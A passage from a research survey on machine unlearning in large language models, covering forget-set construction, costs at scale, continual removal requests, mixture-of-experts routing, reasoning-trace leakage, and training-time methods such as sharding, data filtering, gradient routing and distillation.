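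Strong forgetting could also damage reasoning. In tests on general facts with the same Llama model, a method called PALU removed 93% of the original accuracy, but the model's score on hard reasoning tasks fell by half. With RMU, the model kept 99% of its original reasoning score but forgot much less.

### Asking a model to forget what it never knew

A person who requests removal can list facts about herself, but she can't see which of them the model has learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of mismatch between the forget set and what the model had learned, using 20 invented authors from TOFU. They taught Llama-2-7B ten facts about each author. One forget set contained only five of the ten. Another contained the same five plus five facts the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability of the right answers after 60 steps of gradient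 ascent. All the averages started above 0.99.

| Forget set | Requested facts it knew | Known facts left out | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the known facts | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| The same half, plus unknown facts | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

When the request covered only five of the ten facts about a person, the model's recall of the other five fell about as much as its recall of facts about unrelated authors. Unlearning the first five therefore did almost nothing to remove the rest, beyond general damage to the model. A pharmacist who asks a developer to remove her bankruptcy but doesn't mention her divorce should not expect the divorce to be removed too.

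Adding unknown facts to an unlearning request barely improved forgetting but damaged knowledge about other authors much more. Gradient ascent takes larger steps on improbable text, and a fact the model never learned is improbable from the start. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients for these facts also overlapped much more with those for retained facts. SimNPO takes smaller steps on improbable text, so it might cope better with such requests, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

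Their remedy, CONFS, starts by prompting the model for facts about the person. GPT-4o splits the answers into single facts, and the model is asked further questions to find missing details. The developer then asks for each fact five more times and discards those that the model's answers often contradict. This took about four minutes per author.

Kim and colleagues judged the resulting forget sets by comparing them with the 400 question-answer pairs used to train the model on the 20 authors.

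| How the forget set was made | Questions | True pairs recovered | Questions that match a true pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for questions and answers | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| RWKU's procedure | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| CONFS without the consistency check | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

CONFS does best but still misses most of the true pairs. The comparison is strict, since a pair that states two facts counts as missed if CONFS covers them in separate questions. CONFS at least partly covered more than half of the missed pairs.

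The better forget set helped mainly by preserving other knowledge. After gradient ascent, correct answers about retained authors had an average probability of 0.62 with CONFS and 0.37 with RWKU's procedure. Forgetting was about the same. For ten real people from RWKU, the two procedures gave almost identical results with both gradient ascent and NPO.

CONFS can also include false claims, because a model may consistently output the same invented detail. Kim and colleagues keep these on purpose, since they would appear in the model's answers to users. This suits someone who wants a chatbot to stop generating text about her, but it goes beyond removing the influence of training data.

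### Why some facts resist removal

Some facts remain hard to remove even when the forget set contains exactly the text the model learned them from. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) try to explain this using circuits, the connections between a model's parts that matter most for a given answer. They identify these connections by estimating how much the answer's probability would change if the signal along each one were different.

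They first used trial runs of unlearning to identify examples that were consistently easy or hard to forget, and found a typical circuit for each group. They then scored any other example by comparing its circuit with these two:

difficulty = (1 − s_easy) / ((1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard))

where each s is a similarity between 0 and 1. If an example has a similarity of 0.9 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one, its difficulty is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2.

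Cheng and colleagues used the scores to choose easier and harder forget sets from TOFU. They measured forgetting as 100 minus the ROUGE score on the forget set, averaged over four unlearning methods. The usual 10% split scored 57.8, the easy set 61.1 and the hard set 43.7, which is 14.1 points below the usual split. With NPO, the gap was 18.3 points. Models that unlearned the hard set also lost slightly more of the knowledge they should have kept.

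Easy examples relied mostly on short connections in the early and middle layers, and many shared the same few connections. Hard examples used deeper connections closer to the output, which varied more between examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning can remove an easy fact by disrupting a few important connections, while a hard one requires coordinated changes in many places. This is plausible, but they did not test whether altering the circuits made a hard fact easier to remove.

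The score also takes a lot of computation, and they recommend it for analysis before unlearning rather than for monitoring during training. Its ratings differ from those of an earlier difficulty measure, which rates a fact as hard to forget if small changes to the weights barely affect the probability of its answer. On TOFU, the correlation between the two was −0.27, so facts that one measure rated as hard tended to get slightly easier ratings on the other.

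## Why unlearning is hard at billions of parameters

The survey *SoK* (2025) notes that most unlearning research uses models with seven or eight billion parameters (weights). Many models in everyday use are far larger. A single unlearning update takes little compute even for a model with 70 billion parameters. It is harder to choose the settings, check the result, and work out what the result should have been.

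### What an update costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to predict the token and four to work out how to change the weights. Generating text takes about two. Suppose a developer wants a 70-billion-parameter model to forget 400 short answers, as in TOFU's 10% split. It makes five passes over these and 400 retained answers, at about 100 tokens per example including the question. That comes to 400,000 tokens, so the update takes

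6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

The table compares this with retraining on 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training set. The test in the third row samples 128 answers of 50 tokens for each of 400 questions. The last row covers repeating the update and the test for 27 settings, the number Dorna and colleagues tried for each method.

| Task | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
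| Retraining | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One update | 400,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| One test | 2.6 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 27 updates, each with a test | 80 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Retraining takes nearly 40 million times as many operations as one update. On one H100 graphics processor running at a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the update would take seven minutes and retraining about 500 years.

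Memory is a bigger obstacle. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each step. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.12 terabytes. NPO also needs a frozen copy of the original model, which adds 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

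When Suriyakumar and colleagues tried NPO on a model with 70 billion parameters, it ran out of memory on a machine with eight H200 processors, which hold about 1.13 terabytes in total. They could run existing methods only up to 13 billion parameters. A company that trained the model would have enough hardware, but most university groups would not.

LoRA adapters reduce memory use because the original weights stay frozen and only the small added weights need gradients and optimizer state. Switching the adapters off also recovers the original model, so NPO would need no second copy. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that their method, MASC, gave similar results on TOFU with and without LoRA. Training all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model took 141 seconds, compared with 88 with LoRA, but this was still less than half the time of the fastest competing method. However, Hu and colleagues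 found that relearning easily restores facts unlearned through LoRA.

Even 27 attempts would take only a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining. But someone then has to choose the best of the 27 models, and the most informative measures for choosing require a reference model.

### Why there is no reference model

Making a reference model for TOFU is practical even at this size, because the developer only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues made one for their 70-billion-parameter test. If a fact comes from pretraining, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining, which unlearning is meant to avoid. The next removal request would need another reference model. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls this standard unattainable for any method that has to work at scale.

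Without a reference model, a developer can't calculate forget quality or PrivLeak, because both compare the unlearned model with the reference. For PrivLeak, the developer could assume that the membership test would do no better than chance on the reference model, with an AUC of 0.5. Suppose the true value is 0.6 because the unseen texts are easier to predict. A perfectly unlearned model would then score +20% and appear to have over-forgotten. If the developer adjusted the model until the score reached zero, the forgotten texts would look more like training data than they should.

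These measures can reveal failures that other scores miss. On the Harry Potter novels, MASC's question scores were close to the reference model's, but its PrivLeak was −49%, compared with −57% before unlearning and 8% for the reference model. The membership test could therefore still detect the books almost as easily as before. On TOFU's 10% split, MASC's average forget quality was 3 × 10⁻⁷, far below the 0.05 threshold, and the six other methods in the comparison did even worse. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that current approximate methods do not give reliable privacy guarantees.

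The developer of a 70-billion-parameter model can still show that the model no longer answers certain questions or recites certain passages. But to claim that it behaves as if it had never seen the data, the developer would need evidence of how a model trained without that data behaves.

A developer could use a smaller model as a test case, training it with and without the forget set. This is feasible because pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a ten-thousandth of the computation for the large model. The comparison would be informative about the large model only if unlearning works in much the same way at both sizes.

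### How forgetting changes with size

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this on four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on TOFU, made it unlearn 10% of the authors, and fitted the scores to a power law:

score = C · Nᵃ

where N is the number of parameters and C and a are constants. Before unlearning, the exponent a was 0.269 for ROUGE on the original questions and 0.111 on paraphrased ones. Over this range of sizes, the first score roughly doubles and the second rises by about a third. They conclude that word-for-word memorization grows faster with size than knowledge that survives paraphrasing.

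That conclusion needs some caution because part of the difference comes from larger models guessing better or having a better grasp of how such answers are phrased. Before any training on TOFU, the largest model already scored 0.43 on the original questions and the smallest 0.20. The trend also can't continue at 70 billion parameters, since ROUGE cannot exceed 1 and the largest model was already close to that after fine-tuning.

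After unlearning with either MASC or SimNPO, ROUGE on the forgotten authors was about the same at every model size, while utility was roughly 50% higher in the largest model than in the smallest. This is encouraging, but larger models usually know more to begin with, which could account for some of the difference. With MASC, forgetting is similar across sizes partly by design, because training stops once the forgotten tokens are no longer dominant.

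Models that take both images and text have given less encouraging results. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 about 20 invented people, then trained the models to forget a fifth of those people. The table shows the percentage of answers that still contained the exact personal detail when the question included the person's name.

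| Method | Forgotten people, 7B | Forgotten people, 13B | Retained people, 7B | Retained people, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.1 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Gradient difference | 28.6 | 40.7 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| KL penalty | 27.1 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 67.9 |
| DPO | 42.1 | 44.6 | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| NPO | 21.8 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

With every method, the larger model retained more of the information about people that unlearning was meant to remove. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because larger models store information more redundantly, but a simpler explanation is that unlearning changed the larger model less. The researchers used the same learning rate and number of passes for both sizes, and with every method except DPO, the larger model also retained more of the information it was meant to keep.

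Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, found that model size had no consistent effect on forgetting. They trained models on photographs, documents and questions about 60 invented people, then tried to remove five of those people. One method, MMUnlearner, changes only weights that seem important for the forgotten people. After it was applied to the language part of Qwen3-VL, the models with two, four and eight billion parameters still answered 40%, 45% and 14% of direct questions about those people. The largest model forgot the most, but its accuracy on retained people also fell to 64%, compared with 79% for the two-billion model and 94% for the four-billion model.

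The two studies report opposite results for gradient ascent on the same pair of LLaVA models. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the larger model kept more information about the people it was trained to forget. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model still answered 98% of direct questions about such people, and the larger one only 55%. The datasets and questions differ, but the reversal suggests that training settings matter at least as much as size. A fairer test would tune the method separately for each size and compare retained knowledge at equal levels of forgetting.

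The choice of measure could also explain part of the disagreement with the Qwen2.5 results. ROUGE counts matches on ordinary words, so it may stay level while a model's recall of specific facts changes. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, show how a model can retain facts that a test doesn't detect. They trained models with 20 to 210 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. They then had the models unlearn questions and answers about some of the people in the other half, and tested the models both by asking questions and by giving them the start of a biography to complete.

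After gradient ascent, larger models produced fewer of the answers to the questions but retained more of the biographies. A test consisting only of questions would therefore have missed more of the remaining knowledge as model size grew. This matters for pretrained facts because models usually learn them from ordinary text, while many forget sets consist of questions and answers. However, the largest of these models is more than 300 times smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model, so the trend may not continue to that size.

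The same experiment also repeated some biographies ten times as often as others in training. After unlearning, the smallest model answered fewer than 20% of questions about either group correctly, but it could still complete the frequent biographies about 20 percentage points better than the rare ones. Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect with real facts in OLMo-7B, which forgot rarely mentioned capital cities faster than common ones. A larger training set may contain more copies of a fact, so some of the difficulty at scale may come from the data rather than the number of parameters.

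### Damage from repeated requests

A company with millions of users would receive removal requests continually. On MUSE, models became less useful with each of four requests, and later studies found the same problem over longer sequences of requests. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 8B model lost accuracy rapidly on both forgotten and retained material after only 25 rounds of gradient ascent.

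*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why a model loses other knowledge as it handles successive unlearning requests. First, the damage from each request adds up. Second, requests often involve similar text, so earlier ones weaken knowledge that the developer has not yet tried to remove. If the developer then applies the same amount of unlearning to this partly forgotten text, the model over-forgets it and loses more of its other knowledge.

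To test the second cause, they used NPO, combined with training on a retain set, to remove five groups of TOFU authors. They removed the groups one after another from a single model, and also removed each group separately from a fresh copy of the original model. At similar levels of forgetting, removing a group in sequence did more damage than removing it separately, and the difference grew with later groups.

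Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, ALKN, trains a task vector for each unlearning request and subtracts it from the weights. It sets weaker training targets for text that the model has already partly forgotten, and encourages the updates for different requests to change different weights. They report that ALKN kept over 95% of the model's utility, while some other methods lost all of it.

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, got worse results from ALKN, which in their tests failed to maintain both forgetting and utility as requests accumulated. They argue that changing different weights for each request does not keep the requests separate, because every input passes through the whole network. A later update can therefore bring back facts that an earlier one removed, or push the model even further away from them.

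Their own method, COP, records the main directions of each layer's activations on forgotten text. If these directions are the columns of a matrix V, and G is the gradient for a later request, COP replaces it with

G′ = G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. A weight change based on G′ has no effect on activations that lie entirely within the recorded directions. COP also applies this to training on the retain set, which could otherwise restore forgotten facts. The protection is only approximate in practice, because COP stores a compressed set of directions and does not cover paraphrases of the forgotten text.

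Each request also leaves fewer directions for later updates. For example, if every request used up 32 directions in a layer with 8,192 inputs, none would remain after 256 requests. Belieni and colleagues limit how many directions each request can use up, but a lower limit weakens protection.

Protecting utility can also weaken forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested SimNPO on four successive requests from MUSE's news articles. Between the first request and the fourth, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 to 0.298. With an added term that separates the activations for forgotten and retained text, it fell only from 0.423 to 0.410. But the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 with the added term and rose from 0.56 to 1.00 without it. After the fourth request, a combined score for both goals was nearly the same with the term (0.49) as without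 it (0.46).

These sequences are short compared with what a popular chatbot would face. *SoK* notes that each request often reduces utility by much more than 3%. If each request removed 3% of the remaining utility, the model would have 54% left after 20 requests and 5% after 100. For the model to keep 95% after 10,000 requests, each one could remove only about 0.0005%.

*SoK* suggests unlearning all the requested data together each time, instead of one request after another. The developer would return to the original weights and unlearn the enlarged forget set. This would be computationally feasible. If each of 10,000 requests contained 20 question-answer pairs, one update on all of them would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, 75,000 times fewer than retraining. But the developer would have to keep all the text that people had asked it to delete, and larger forget sets are harder to remove.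 When Sun and colleagues removed five people instead of one, the models revealed more about the forgotten people in 16 of 20 comparisons.

### Models with many experts

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many separate networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. One version of Qwen3 has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. An unlearning update therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would for a 3-billion-parameter model, but training every weight still requires memory for all 30 billion.

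An early study, *SEUF* (2024), found that unlearning worked less well on mixture-of-experts models than on dense ones, which use all their weights for every token. Unlearning training often changed which experts the router selected, and this also damaged experts that had little to do with the forgotten data.

According to Zhu and colleagues, unlearning can lower the probability of a forgotten answer either by changing the experts that hold the fact or by having the router send the question to other experts. Training tends to change the router and leave much of the knowledge in place, because the router controls access to every expert in its layer and has larger gradients than the experts.

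They measure this with routing stability, the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning divided by the number of distinct experts selected before or after. If a router selects eight experts per token, a value of 0.21 means only about three stay the same. GRIP, their method, limits how the router can change. On retained text, the scores of the experts the router had selected must not change, and the scores of the other experts must not rise enough for them to be selected. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MUSE, with forgetting held at roughly the same level with and without GRIP.

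| Method | Routing stability | With GRIP | Retained knowledge | With GRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.96 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| KL penalty | 0.32 | 0.96 | 21.3 | 42.7 |
| NPO | 0.43 | 0.94 | 12.6 | 41.6 |
| RMU | 0.37 | 0.95 | 14.2 | 40.5 |

Three of the four methods come close to the 44.6 that Zhu and colleagues quote for a dense model, although that figure comes from an earlier paper and a different model. Gradient difference remains very destructive even with stable routing. Freezing the router's weights is not enough, because the activations reaching it still change. In a test with RMU on WMDP's computer security questions, accuracy on retained questions was 0.32 with frozen router weights and 0.65 with GRIP.

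Zhu and colleagues tested whether the old experts still held forgotten knowledge by forcing the unlearned model to use the experts the original router would have selected. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 0.26, about the level of guessing, to 0.37. With GRIP it rose only from 0.24 to 0.27. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary unlearning had hidden some of the knowledge, though most of it did not return.

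GRIP preserves the original model's routing, but a reference model trained without the forget set might have learned to route text differently. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could be significant for large forget sets. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that text in the forget set often relies heavily on a few experts that retained text seldom uses, so ordinary training on a retain set does little to protect those experts. Their method gives more weight to the retained tokens that use those experts.

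### Facts in the reasoning text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A fact that a model was trained to forget can appear in those steps, where users may be able to read it. For example, a model might write that a pharmacist's shop closed when she went bankrupt in 2009, and then answer that it does not know what happened to her.

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning steps to TOFU's questions and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on them. They then applied unlearning to the answer, the reasoning, or both. The table shows results on the 1% split. A higher forgetting score means that less of the original content remains.

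| Training | Answer forgotten | Reasoning forgotten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the answer | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent on the reasoning | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent on both | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| "I don't know" as the answer | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Uncertain reasoning, then "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Training the model to answer "I don't know" removed most of the original answers but left nearly all of the reasoning intact. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count this as a success. Replacing the reasoning with plausible but inconclusive steps gave a better balance, but scored only 0.39 for answers and 0.18 for reasoning on the 10% split.

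Preventing the model from reasoning does not solve the problem. When Yoon and colleagues made the unlearned models skip their reasoning or keep it very short, some forgotten answers came back. One model appeared to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but still gave many of the original answers when it didn't reason. Developers therefore need to test a reasoning model in every mode that users can select.

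The exact scores are harder to interpret because the comparison includes no reference model that never learned the facts. Such a model might still write many similar steps, so a perfect forgetting score may not be the right target. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning used for training, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning may not resemble that of real models.

### Use in deployed models

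These experiments all used research copies of open models, and none documents a developer removing data from a model that serves the public. Zhu and colleagues changed the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model. In their 70-billion-parameter test, Suriyakumar and colleagues used UCD, which adjusts the model's answers without changing its weights. These results don't show how well unlearning would work on a larger commercial model that also has many experts, writes out its reasoning and receives a steady stream of requests.

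## Training models so that data can be removed later

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training lets every document influence every weight. A developer who expects removal requests can limit how far each document's influence spreads, or keep unwanted text out of training.

### Splitting the data into shards

The best-known way to limit a document's influence is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe these steps:

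1. Split the training data at random into separate shards, for example 20.
2. Train one model on each shard, without exchanging anything between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.

To delete a record, the developer finds its shard, loads the copy of that shard's model saved before training on the slice containing the record, and resumes training from there without the record. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so they don't need retraining. This is exact unlearning, because the results have the same distribution as if the whole system had been trained in the same way without the record.

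One deletion affects a twentieth of the system, and slicing saves up to a third of that retraining on average. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If K requests fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

With 20 shards and 50 requests, this comes to about 18.5 shards. Handling the requests one at a time would take more work, since 50 shard retrainings are equivalent to training the whole system two and a half times. A developer who can predict which data people will withdraw can reduce the retraining by grouping those data in a few small shards.

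Sharding can also make the system less accurate. On a simple task with shopping records, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests 4.6 times faster than by full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, sharding reduced the work of handling 39 requests by only a factor of 1.4. The right category was among the system's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often, because each model had seen too few examples of each category.

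Performance would probably drop more for language models, because each one would be trained on only a twentieth of the text. The developer would also have to run all 20 models and combine their probabilities for every token. With 50 slices per shard, the developer would have 1,000 saved copies, which would take up about 140 terabytes if each model had 70 billion parameters.

Facts that appear in many documents create a further problem. If the 147 documents that contain words from "Never Gonna Give You Up" were scattered at random across 20 shards, every shard would almost certainly contain at least one of them.

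Qiu and colleagues describe versions of SISA that keep a single pretrained model frozen and apply the method only to small components added during fine-tuning. This keeps the saved copies small and gives every shard the same general knowledge. Bourtoule and colleagues' results suggest that starting from a pretrained model helps. When they did so with an image model and ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point.

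The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on customers' letters could remove one customer's letters exactly, but it could not remove information about the pharmacist's bankruptcy if the pretrained model had already learned it from the web.

### Replaying the training run

Saved copies of the model also allow exact removal without shards. A developer would save a copy at regular intervals during training and record the batch order and the random settings. To remove a document, the developer would return to the last copy saved before the document first appeared and repeat the rest of the run without it.

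Replay saves half the training on average when the data to be removed is one document at a random point in a single pass. But the earliest of K documents appears, on average, after 1/(K + 1) of the run, so removing 50 would mean repeating about 98% of it. Replay also requires the most computation for documents from early in training, and the *Hubble* experiments suggest that these may leave the least trace. Replay is feasible for a short fine-tuning run, but repeating the whole run is feasible then too.

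### Filtering before training

A developer who already knows what a model should not learn can remove the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep the models from learning information that could help someone make a biological weapon.

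Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list based on relevant research papers. A small classifier then selects which of these to drop. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computation used for training. A stricter version without the classifier dropped 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They also found that WMDP's biology questions are a flawed measure of hazardous knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When the models rated each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models scored at chance.

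The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking could. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' scores.

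An attacker could train for longer than 10,000 steps at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if it never learned that fact in training, so the filtered models still did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a research abstract with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

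Dropping whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to label individual tokens, then either ignored the unwanted ones during training or replaced them with a placeholder. In principle, a newspaper article could lose only the sentence about the pharmacist's bankruptcy.

Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology by filtering the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a 7,000th of the computation, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. Both methods became more effective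 as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. However, medicine is a broad field with a distinctive vocabulary, and one private fact would probably be harder for a classifier to recognise.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A model trained on filtered data still learns from any unwanted text that the filter misses. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues propose training on all the text but controlling which weights each piece of text updates. They add extra neurons to some layers, make text labelled for removal change mainly those neurons, and delete them after training. A few steps of ordinary training then repair some of the damage.

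Gradient routing can also remove knowledge learned from unlabelled text. Once the extra neurons help to predict a subject, new text on that subject produces smaller errors, so the other weights learn less from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They tested it with a small model trained on children's stories, using every story that mentioned trees or forests as the forget set. When some of those stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But the more text they routed, the worse the model became at predicting the other stories.

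One experiment routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the extra neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on hazardous biology text and by 1.9 on ordinary text, so the immediate damage was not selective. After some repair training and brief retraining on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on hazardous text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. This is evidence of modest separation.

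Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject and train on three kinds of text:

- Text labelled for removal changes only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as safe, they set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
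- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently. In one test, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. About 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. The final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the rest of the model. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

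They then trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. The table shows how much fine-tuning it took to bring the loss on biology articles back to that of an ordinary model. Each step included 260,000 tokens about biology.

| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
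| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Gradient masking made general training 5% to 6% less efficient. This lower efficiency may explain its small lead over the weaker filter, because after an adjustment for general performance, the two models recovered at about the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning. The evidence is stronger that both filtering and masking withstood fine-tuning about seven times as long as RMU. However, the models were very small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only their loss on text, not whether they could answer questions.

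Gradient masking requires the developer to choose a subject before training. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) avoids this by giving every text an identifier, which switches on a particular subset of a pool of neurons whenever that text appears. All texts share the model's other neurons, which are always active. Other texts keep overwriting what the shared neurons memorize but interfere less with the text's own subset, so its exact wording collects there. The developer removes it by switching off the whole pool.

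Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The method closed at least half the gap between the models' loss on repeated stories and on unseen ones, without making the models worse at unseen stories. In a smaller test, it still worked when 10% of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it worked much less well when 50% did. The developer therefore has to recognise most copies of a text, which would be difficult for a song quoted inside a restaurant review. The method also targets exact wording, so the shared neurons could still learn that the pharmacist went bankrupt.

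They also tried simple gradient masking on repeated texts, with worse results. The model learned more slowly, and deleting the reserved neurons damaged it because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Shilov and colleagues switch off the reserved weights for safe text, which probably reduces this dependence.

Mixture-of-experts models consist partly of separate parts called experts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this structure to move knowledge after pretraining. Their method, REX, copies the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, which cannot be used for general text. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

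In a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 32% to 43% with REX and from 44% to 78% with RMU.

The comparison probably favours REX, because REX adds the new experts back during later fine-tuning, so that they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and removes them again before release. RMU has no equivalent part to remove. The result is good evidence that a developer can keep training its own model without restoring the knowledge, but weaker evidence that the released model would resist fine-tuning by outsiders.

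### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to show that a model can behave like one that lacks certain knowledge and still hold that knowledge. They trained a student that knew English and Korean to imitate a teacher that had never seen Korean, until their predictions were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean text, the student learned it much faster. A second student, which began with random weights and imitated the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did.

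They then used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Students with fresh weights were again much harder to retrain on the forgotten material, in some cases almost as hard as a model trained on filtered data. The student learns only from the teacher's predictions, so knowledge that no longer affects those predictions does not carry over. A fact that still occasionally appears in the teacher's predictions could carry over, and students of poorly unlearned teachers did worse.

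To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of random weights:

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value before the noise is added. A larger α makes the forgotten knowledge harder to restore, but the student then needs more training to recover its other abilities.

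At its strongest, this method, called UNDO, matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data. Lee and colleagues report that it took 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data. However, they counted training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds about a third to the computation. With batches of equal size, the true figure would be roughly 80% to 107%. Needing few labels is also less of an advantage if a filter that uses as little compute as O'Brien and colleagues' is good enough. UNDO therefore makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil a model, for example to make a smaller version.

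Most of this evidence comes from models with 100 million parameters. On the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by almost five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student had too little training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in the original pretraining.

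### Requests that arrive after release

Suppose the pharmacist makes her request a year after the model's release. If the developer has published the weights, none of these methods can change the copies other people have downloaded. A developer that runs the model itself can replace it, but most of the methods depend on choices the developer must make before training.

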